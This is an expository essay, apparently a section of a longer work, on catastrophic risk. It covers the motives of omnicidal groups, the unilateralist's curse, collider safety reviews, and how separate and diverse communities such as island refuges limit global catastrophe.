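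People who talk about destroying the world have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman's cases show how much these aims can differ. One case is RISE, a group that the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* places in Chicago in the 1970s.

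| Who | What they wanted | Who would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | An apocalyptic war | Its leader, as a new Christ |
| RISE | The death of nearly everyone | A few enlightened revolutionaries, to repopulate the Earth |
| Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | The collapse of civilisation | People living without modern technology |
| Gaia Liberation Front | The removal of humankind from the planet | Nobody |

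Only the Gaia Liberation Front wanted no survivors, and the evidence is a manifesto rather than an attack. The manifesto is subtitled "A Modest Proposal", like Jonathan Swift's satire, so it is unclear how seriously its writers meant it. Negative utilitarianism provides the neatest argument for killing everyone, and the philosopher R. N. Smart described its "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958. Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual explicitly adopt the doctrine as a platform.

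An agent's aim also affects which methods it would accept. RISE needed an Earth that people could still live on. Torres expects a negative utilitarian to prefer a method very likely to kill everyone over one that would leave many people alive and suffering. So p varies between world-destroying technologies, and it should be lowest for methods that spare nobody, because the agents in most of the known cases would have rejected them.

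Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group with both intent and considerable means, including money and trained scientists. After it failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about ninety million times that number of deaths.

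Bostrom cites Aum as evidence of motive. He thinks that Aum and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite Aum as evidence that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities. The two views are compatible, since Aum shows both that p is above zero for organised groups as well as for lone individuals, and that a determined group with resources can fall far short of its aims.

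### Wanting to and being able to

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that few people who want mass destruction could bring it about. One possible reason is that advanced technical work usually takes years of patience and cooperation, which a person consumed by hatred or delusion may not manage. Multiplying N by a p taken from the general population doesn't account for this, because it assumes people with access are as likely to be murderous as anyone else.

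To see how much the objection could matter, suppose that one person in a million wants everyone dead. That is 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and these 8,000 are as likely as anyone else to have it, the expected number with both the desire and the skill is 0.8. If they are ten times less likely than others to have the skill, the expected number is 0.08.

Kallenborn and Ackerman are also reassured because they think a lone individual would currently find it much harder than a group to do harm on this scale, and the members of a group must share a motive. Few ideologies could persuade several people to kill everyone. Private despair or a delusion may be enough to motivate one person, but it is hard to recruit others with either.

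Larger groups are also more likely to be exposed. If each member had a 10 per cent chance per year of giving the plot away, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 41 per cent for a group of five and over 99 per cent for a group of fifty. The same arithmetic makes a large population dangerous, but here it works against the plotters. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that even a Type-1 vulnerability probably requires some minimum number of people coordinating.

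Less capable attackers might find an indirect route. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine someone sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid that is heading for the Earth. The sabotage could take fairly modest skills, but it would kill everyone only if such an asteroid was already on its way and there was no time for a second mission. Easier acts of this kind tend to depend more on circumstances that the attacker doesn't control.

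The weakest part of any estimate is p, because nobody has ever had a reliable way to kill everyone. Researchers have to infer what people would do with one from threats, manifestos and much smaller crimes. The inferred rate could be too high, since someone who fantasises about the end of the world might recoil if it were possible. It could also be too low. Torres notes that some kinds of agent might become dangerous only once the means are widely available, and Bostrom expects many more people to get the idea after a first attack.

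The closest thing to a direct test is the record of states with nuclear weapons. Between them, they have held those weapons for roughly 500 years, and none has tried to destroy civilisation. But even if each state had a 0.6 per cent chance of trying every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none would have tried. The rate in the example, 1 in 100 million, is 600,000 times lower, and we have no record that would let us distinguish the two rates. Heads of state may also be a poor guide to what a million private citizens would do.

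The rate can also change with the society. Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humankind and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

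A novel can't show how common such people are, but Ye illustrates a gap in the objection from competence. Hatred may make it hard to acquire technical skill, but it doesn't remove skill someone already has, and Ye was a gifted scientist before she had any wish to harm humanity.

### What happens when the tools get easier

The reassurances about competence, recruitment and leaks all depend on the act being difficult, so they would all weaken if it became easier. In the example with 8,000 people who want everyone dead, suppose better tools raise the share of people with enough skill from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The expected number of the 8,000 who have the skill rises from 0.8 to 80, or from 0.08 to 8 if they are still ten times less likely than others to have it. If everybody could do it, all 8,000 could, and the negative correlation between motive and competence would no longer offer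 any protection.

Easier tools would also reduce the number of people needed for an attack. Someone who can act alone doesn't need an ideology that others can share, and has no accomplices who might inform on them. This is why Bostrom's distinction between an attack that takes one person an afternoon and one that takes a team a year matters so much.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe such a trend in biotechnology, where advances reduce the education, skill and experience the work requires. They report that experts disagree about where it leads. Some think technical obstacles will persist and the threat is exaggerated, while others regard at least some of the dangers as close to inevitable. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though not zero.

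They add that future advances, including artificial intelligence, may lower the barriers considerably. AI systems have become far more capable since they wrote that in 2023, so their estimate may be out of date. The risk depends heavily on how much of the necessary skill people can put into words. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect it to be much lower if a technology requires knowledge that comes only from years of experience, in which case published instructions would be of little use to most readers. An AI system that could talk a beginner through the practical difficulties would remove part of that protection.

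## Whether someone would use it by mistake

An agent with no wish to harm anyone can destroy a civilisation by misjudging what an act will do. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt, thinking they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

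*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can carry out an act that affects the rest. Each agent estimates the value of the act, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful act will therefore happen if the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive, however cautious the others are.

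### The most optimistic agent decides

In their model, each agent's estimate is the act's true value V plus a random error. The probability that one agent wrongly approves a harmful act is

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Suppose V is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula for many agents, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five acts, and 97 per cent for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and each agent alone would make the right decision 84 per cent of the time.

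The result depends on how harmful the act is compared with the size of the errors. If V were −3, the chance that at least one of twenty agents goes ahead would be only about 3 per cent. The end of civilisation has an enormous negative value, so the curse could lead someone to cause it only if their estimate can be wrong by about as much. That can happen when people disagree about whether the harm would occur at all, because a scientist who believes a catastrophe is impossible leaves it out of the estimate.

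### Independent errors and shared errors

People who rely on different data and theories tend to go wrong in different ways, so diversity of knowledge and methods makes errors more independent. That independence makes the curse worse if any agent can act alone. If the twenty agents belonged to four schools of thought, and the members of each school always made the same error, the chance that somebody acts would fall from 97 to 50 per cent.

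The same independence helps if the agents pool their estimates first. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average of N independent estimates is 1/√N. The table gives the chance that an act with a true value of −1 goes ahead.

| How the group decides | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act, with independent errors | 16% | 58% | 97% |
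| Anyone may act, and all make the same error | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| The group acts only if the average of independent estimates is positive | 16% | 1.3% | 0.0004% |

Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about group judgement. If a group's members are reasonably competent and their errors are independent, adding members tends to bring the average estimate closer to the truth but push the highest estimate further above it. Diversity of knowledge is therefore protective when the decision depends on the average estimate, but dangerous when it depends on the highest.

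Diversity of motives adds a separate problem. The agents in the model share a goal, but an agent with a different goal could estimate everything correctly and still harm everyone else.

### Remedies and the case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, an agent who is acting for the common good, and who could act alone, should become less willing to act alone. The change should be large enough to remove the unilateralist's curse if everyone made it. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

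The agents could share their data and reasoning. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, and it may be dangerous if the act they disagree about is releasing information. People also often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

An agent can instead correct for the curse on its own. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has often overestimated the prize. An agent can likewise ask what the act would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower than its own. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial acts are equally common, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. With a threshold of 1, four agents would carry out an act worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, but would still carry out an act worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time.

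Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They could obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In the example with five agents, a majority would approve the harmful act only about 3 per cent of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

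National laws may only shift the problem to nations, because the most optimistic nation can then act for the world. It is also unclear who should vote. If only agents able to perform the act can vote, the vote excludes those who never developed the ability because they thought the act too dangerous.

Giving everyone a veto would prevent anyone from acting alone by mistake, but it would also make good measures easier to block. If any one of twenty agents can block a measure worth +1, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will misjudge it and block it. That measure could be protection against a world-destroying technology.

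Conformity can also stop someone from acting alone when that would be beneficial. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, highlights this concession.

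They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the good record of defiant scientists may amount to one lucky bet on the benefits of science rather than thousands of separate successes.

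The record has a more basic defect for world-destroying technologies, because nobody would survive a fatal mistake to record it. A strict rule covering only acts that might kill everyone would not have applied to Ellsberg, but it would still need an exception for people who break ranks to warn others.

### Accidents that everyone would have approved

None of these remedies helps when everybody makes the same mistake. Bostrom calls a technology a Type-0 vulnerability if it carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering it. The accident must come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, so the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they could all have agreed to stop. A world government could therefore make this mistake as easily as any of twenty rival states. In his example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment creates a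 small lump of hypothetical "strange matter", which then converts the whole planet into strange matter.

Rivalry can also lead to a slightly different kind of accident. Bostrom imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have shown whether it would. Their leaders might have wanted everyone to wait but gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Nobody would have wanted a catastrophe, but a failure to coordinate would have been part of the cause.

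In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or water. Robert Oppenheimer had the matter investigated, and the calculations indicated that it would not happen. According to a 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions released.

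Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds that report convincing. The report left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but gave no numerical risk. Yet according to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large.

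Other calculations from the same field went wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation.

### Experiments that nature has already run

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN in Geneva later raised similar fears. People worried that collisions might create a strangelet (a small lump of strange matter) or a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or trigger a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues rejected all three on theoretical grounds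 and added evidence from cosmic rays.

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of which collide with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

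The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider smashes two beams head-on, so its products can be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues expect any tiny black hole to evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it would probably have an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would long ago have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, yet both still exist. If black holes were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop those made by cosmic rays. Any that could quickly destroy the Earth would also have destroyed these stars, which still exist.

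Jaffe and colleagues cited the Moon's survival as evidence against dangerous strangelets, since cosmic rays have struck its bare surface for billions of years. They admitted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets could get around this evidence, and they relied mainly on theory.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however rare those are. To avoid this selection effect, they looked at other planets. None from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, although we could have observed it if one had.

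A change in the state of empty space would kill observers the moment it reached them, so they couldn't estimate how often it happens by looking at other planets. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such disasters were frequent, few regions would survive for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural disasters of these kinds sterilise a habitable planet no more than about once per billion years. The RHIC review suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders at no more than 1 in 10^12 per year.

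In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 on the RHIC reviewers' most cautious assumptions. He also argued that we can't infer anything from the Earth's age about dangers that can strike only planets that already exist. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and apply the argument from the Earth's age to the change in empty space, which could also prevent planets from forming.

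The bound applies to a human experiment only if nature performs equivalent ones more often. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that become possible only after people develop technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms or nanotechnology. On Nielsen's planet of magnesium sands, billions of years without a fire would be no evidence about what happens when a chemist first combines oxygen with an intense spark.

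### When the calculation may be wrong

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term alone is one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

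The flaw could lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which was a failure of theory. The Castle Bravo scientists understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. One analysis of the strangelet risk at RHIC used about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

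*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, spoke of a black-hole probability below 10^-40. Any realistic chance that the argument behind that number is flawed is far larger, so almost all the remaining risk comes from that possibility.

The size of that risk depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues illustrate this for the LHC with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Nobody had shown that it was higher either. Their argument establishes that the safety reports claimed too much precision, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

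More uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero can hardly fall any further. The argument also doesn't rule out every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no plausible way for it to do so, not dropping it looks just as risky.

### What extra review teams add

A second review reduces the risk if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose each of two reviews has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, both reviews fail only once in a million cases. But if all the reviews rely on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, adding more of them can't bring the chance of joint failure below 1 in 10,000. The second review then achieves nearly all the possible improvement.

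The RHIC reviews suggest that shared errors are a real problem. Two groups assessed the strangelet risk, and both at first considered their astronomical bounds reassuring enough. Kent reports that Jaffe and colleagues originally wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allowed for hundreds of thousands of expected deaths. They removed the remark after Kent, who belonged to neither group, criticised it. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out the selection effect.

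Four of the five LHC reviewers in 2008 worked in CERN's own theory division. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) observes that they also sounded more certain than the technical paper they relied on, which one of them, Mangano, had co-written. Their argument about black holes still gave real protection against error because it had separate stages, and the evidence from dense stars could hold even if the theory that black holes evaporate was wrong.

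Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of layering, along with independent replication. They also suggest having a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. The benefit comes from using different knowledge and methods, so a team from another discipline may be worth more than several from the same discipline.

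The risk also depends on how many reviews a laboratory must pass. Suppose an experiment would be fatal, and each review independently has a 1 per cent chance of approving it. If ten laboratories each commission one review and go ahead when it is favourable, there is about a 10 per cent chance that somebody runs the experiment. If every laboratory must pass all ten reviews, the chance falls to 1 in 10^20, though it would be higher if the reviews shared errors. Rival states with separate regulators have the first arrangement unless they agree on something stricter. A singleton could impose the second, but if all its scientists had the same training, ten reviews might be worth little more than one.

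## How separate and dissimilar communities limit the damage

A world-destroying technology, used on purpose or by mistake, kills everyone only if its effects reach everyone. The first half of the maximum diversity defence is that this is unlikely when people live in many separate communities that are vulnerable to different things.

### The arithmetic of separate communities

Suppose there are k communities, and let q now stand for the chance that an attack destroys any one of them. If they fail independently, two particular communities both fail with probability q × q, and all k fail with probability

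q^k

With q = 0.1 and five communities, that is 1 in 100,000. Each further community makes total loss ten times less likely.

Now add a common-cause failure, a single event that destroys all the communities together. If its probability is c, the chance of losing everyone is

c + (1 − c) × q^k

The table shows the result for q = 0.1.

| Communities | No common cause | 1% common cause | 0.1% common cause |
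|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 0.101% |
| 20 | practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |

If the chance of a common cause destroying every community is 1 per cent, going from five communities to a million lowers the total risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Keeping five communities and cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent makes the total risk about ten times smaller. Once there are a few communities, removing shared weaknesses therefore reduces the risk much more than adding communities does.

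The simple formula is also unreliable when the weapon's strength is unknown. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to be weak (q = 0.01) or strong (q = 0.19). The average q is still 0.1, but the chance that all five communities fall rises to about 1 in 8,000, because a strong weapon is strong against all of them.

Separation also doesn't reduce the average loss. If the whole population lives in one community, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everyone. If it lives in two equal communities, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing both and an 18 per cent chance of losing exactly one. The expected loss is 10 per cent of the population either way. Bostrom counts the death of at least 15 per cent of the population as devastation, and by that threshold the divided civilisation is nearly twice as likely to be devastated but a tenth as likely to end.

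### Insurance in ecology

Ecologists have studied a similar kind of protection. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, analysed what they called the insurance hypothesis, the idea that having many species protects an ecosystem against decline because some will probably keep functioning when others fail. For example, if a dry summer stunts one grass, a hardier one might fill the gap. Yachi and Loreau used a mathematical model, not field data, and found that extra species could make an ecosystem's output steadier and also raise its average.

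Hector, Hautier and colleagues (2010), in *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity through population asynchrony*, tested the idea on 480 plots at eight European sites. Each plot contained between one and 32 plant species, and the researchers measured its growth over three years. With each doubling of the number of species, the year-to-year variation in growth, measured as a percentage of average growth, fell by about 5 percentage points for the plot as a whole but rose by about 11 points for individual species.

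The benefit came partly from species having their bad years at different times. Among two-species plots, output was steadier where one species tended to do well when the other did badly. Hector and colleagues note that if all the species rose and fell together, they would behave like a single species.

A standard formula from statistics, also used for investment portfolios, shows how much this matters. If k equal members each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

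σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ)

As k grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. A hundred uncorrelated species would together fluctuate a tenth as much as one. With a correlation of 0.25, they would fluctuate about half as much as one, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce that.

The evidence that diversity insures ecosystems against change has improved. In *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* (2012), Bouvier, Venail and colleagues called it scarce and controversial, but in *Biodiversity as insurance* (2021), Loreau, Barbier and colleagues judged that ecologists now had strong evidence that diversity has a stabilising effect. According to research on microbes in *The illusion of functional stability*, redundancy is not the same as insurance, because species that can do the same job insure one another only if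 they respond differently when conditions change.

These studies are about steady output in a changeable environment. They don't show that having different vulnerabilities would save a population from a deliberate attack, because an attacker, unlike the weather, can look for weaknesses that many species share.

### Software monoculture

People who write computer worms do look for such weaknesses. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. They cited estimates that put its market share at 94 or 97 per cent. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so a worm that could infect one could infect almost any other.

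The report distinguished two ways to prepare for failure: keeping spare machines and using machines of different kinds. Spares protect against random faults, since two identical computers seldom break down by chance on the same day. But a worm can spread to every machine that has the same flaw, including the spares, and only using different kinds of machines can limit that damage. The report therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

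Geer and colleagues supported this with reasoning and examples, but did not measure how much damage a more varied population of computers would have avoided. One example was the Slammer worm, which used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Many users had not installed the fix, so a shared weakness can remain long after it is discovered.

The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also had an interest in the argument. Its members included competitors of Microsoft, as Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) pointed out. Daniel Geer left his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake, which said it had not sanctioned the report. None of this refutes the argument, which predates the dispute. Geer later wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the group had invented nothing, and that the computer scientist Stephanie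 Forrest had probably been the first to use the word "monoculture", in 1997.

One of the report's own examples shows the limits of its proposed cap. The NIMDA worm could spread through any of five separate flaws, all in Microsoft's software. An attacker could similarly write a worm that exploits one flaw in each of two operating systems, and it could infect both halves of a population split evenly between them.

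Microsoft later made Windows computers differ somewhat in their vulnerabilities. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the company announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble code to resist viruses and worms. This kind of scrambling puts parts of the same program in different places in memory on different computers, so an attack written for one arrangement often fails on another, though the computers still do the same work.

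Some protective differences need not bring dangerous ones with them. Two towns can plant different varieties of wheat, or buy pumps from different makers, without coming to want different things. Such differences are easier to arrange than living on separate islands, but they protect only against dangers that depend on the wheat or the pumps.

### Islands as refuges

Remote islands are about as separate as large human communities get today. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people, as places where humanity might survive an extreme pandemic. A follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 national indices into a score between 0 and 1, giving Australia 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. The scores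 compare islands with each other and are not probabilities of survival.

The follow-up found that islands did relatively well early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Those with fewer visitors a year, and those further from the nearest landmass, did better, according to Newswise. But COVID-19 was a mild test of whether islands could serve as a refuge for the human species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a disease that ended humanity would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. Its author knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic being the main cause of human extinction, but a pathogen that someone designed to kill everyone might be very different.

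In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) looked for islands that could still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after a disaster that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war whose fires fill the upper atmosphere with soot. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared most resilient.

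In Boyd and Wilson's case study, New Zealand had enough food but was still not safe, because its energy supply was precarious and it could not make many essential components itself. Without trade, tractors and refrigeration could fail while there was still plenty of food in the fields. Boyd and Wilson think the country could end up with roughly eighteenth-century farming and no modern industry. They admit that earlier work on island refuges, including their own, may not have given trade enough weight.

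An island can therefore keep people alive without keeping a technological civilisation going. If every surviving community fell back to pre-industrial life and none ever recovered, that would still be an existential catastrophe. The defence can prevent one only if at least one surviving community is able to rebuild.

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand a range of global catastrophes, from nuclear war and volcanic eruptions to cyberattacks and pandemics. They found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. They based their comparison of countries largely on how often the literature mentioned or implied each one, and describe it as illustrative rather than a ranking.

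Their review also shows why several different refuges are better than several copies of the best one. The sea around an island softens a sudden drop in temperature and makes it easier to close the border, but exposes the coast to tsunamis if an asteroid hits the ocean. Wind and solar power reduce the need for imported fuel, but produce less when soot or ash dims the sky. Five islands that all needed the same imported spare parts might fail together, while a remote island and a mountainous inland region would be unlikely to fail for the same reason.

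### What trade and travel do to independence

Travel makes distance less protective even when only a tiny share of travellers carry an infection, because small chances add up over many travellers just as they do over many agents. How quickly a government can close the border therefore matters a great deal. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that their ranking left this factor relatively unexplored.

New Zealand's wildlife shows the same effect over a longer period. Isolation kept many pests and diseases out, but people and goods now carry them in, according to *New Virus Diagnostic Approaches to Ensuring the Ongoing Plant Biosecurity of Aotearoa*. Introduced species and diseases, along with habitat loss, have contributed to the extinction of at least 80 species.

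Long isolation can itself create a weakness. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Distance had kept those diseases out for thousands of years, so people had no immunity to them. Communities that had avoided a disease through isolation would share this weakness, so contact with the outside world could harm many of them at once.

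Places that exchange few visitors can still depend on the same infrastructure. For example, communities on different continents may get their fertiliser through the same strait. Jehn and colleagues discuss "pinch points", where important trade routes, cables or other systems converge. A moderate volcanic eruption or a local war at one of them could disrupt trade and communications around the world.

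Yet cutting every link between communities would also remove the protection that trade can provide. According to Jehn and colleagues, after the 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the climate, Europe avoided famine only by importing food from Russia. They also warn that banning food exports during a catastrophe could spread the harm from one trading partner to the next.

Ecology has a version of this trade-off. *Biodiversity as spatial insurance in heterogeneous landscapes* (Loreau, Mouquet and Gonzalez, 2003) modelled separate local ecosystems whose species could move between them. When species moved too little, they couldn't reach new places where they would do well, and when they moved too much, the same few took over everywhere. Diversity provided the most insurance at an intermediate rate of movement. The model didn't include weapons or infections that could travel with the species, so the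 best rate of contact may be lower for people facing such threats.

Human communities can also trade in ordinary times and prepare to manage alone for a while. For New Zealand, preparing would mean securing enough fuel to keep farms running. Boyd et al. argue in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* that this matters beyond the country itself, because islands like it may be especially likely to survive some global catastrophes. An independent fuel supply would remove a shared cause of failure without requiring anyone to give up trade beforehand.

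Different institutions can also keep a single bad decision from affecting everyone. If every government waits for the same international body to recommend closing borders, and that body is slow, they will all close them too late. Governments that decide separately will make more mistakes in total, but they probably won't all make the same one. Jehn and colleagues found support in the literature for decentralised decisions, and for international cooperation on threats that no country can handle alone.

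### Hanson on the merging of cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that losing cultural variety is dangerous even if nobody attacks anyone. He calls this danger cultural drift. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he discusses a Quillette essay on what its subtitle calls "Modernity's Monoculture Mistake".

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes the comparison with biology that Hanson starts from. Some features belong to a whole species rather than to individuals, and he thinks evolution improves these faster when there are many small species. He calls the corresponding shared features of human societies "culture". A single household can try out a new gadget, but it can't easily change norms about marriage or status. He thinks these norms improve mainly when societies with better ones outlast or outgrow the others.

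He thinks several changes have broken this process. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and these merged into one dominant elite culture. With more health, wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so old norms go out of date quickly. Activists promote new norms for reasons mostly unrelated to whether they help a culture last. The main selection left comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

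Hanson still holds this view. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan introduces a recent long interview with the line "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it", and presents the problem as threatening to end our civilisation.

The formula for separate communities also applies here. Several independent cultures are much less likely to all drift into fatal decline than a single world culture is, and a single culture would have no outsiders left to copy. This decline has no destroyer, so it falls outside the five links, but it is a reason to think that diversity of motives and methods can protect a civilisation as well as endanger it.

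*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, interprets his worry as a lack of both variation and selection pressure. Critics dispute how much either matters now. One objection is that societies no longer need to die for others to learn from their mistakes, because researchers can breed better crops and develop vaccines instead of waiting for a famine or plague to replace one culture with another. Some critics also think much of what Hanson calls drift is progress, as people abandon norms that never had a good reason behind them.

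The objection about science is strongest for problems that people can see and agree on. It is weaker for harm that builds up over generations, since a society may value the habit that causes it. But Hanson also needs to show that the shared culture is heading for decline and not merely changing, which is the harder part of his case. A norm that once helped a culture spread may have been cruel or may no longer be useful, so the loss of selection pressure doesn't by itself show that the culture is getting worse.

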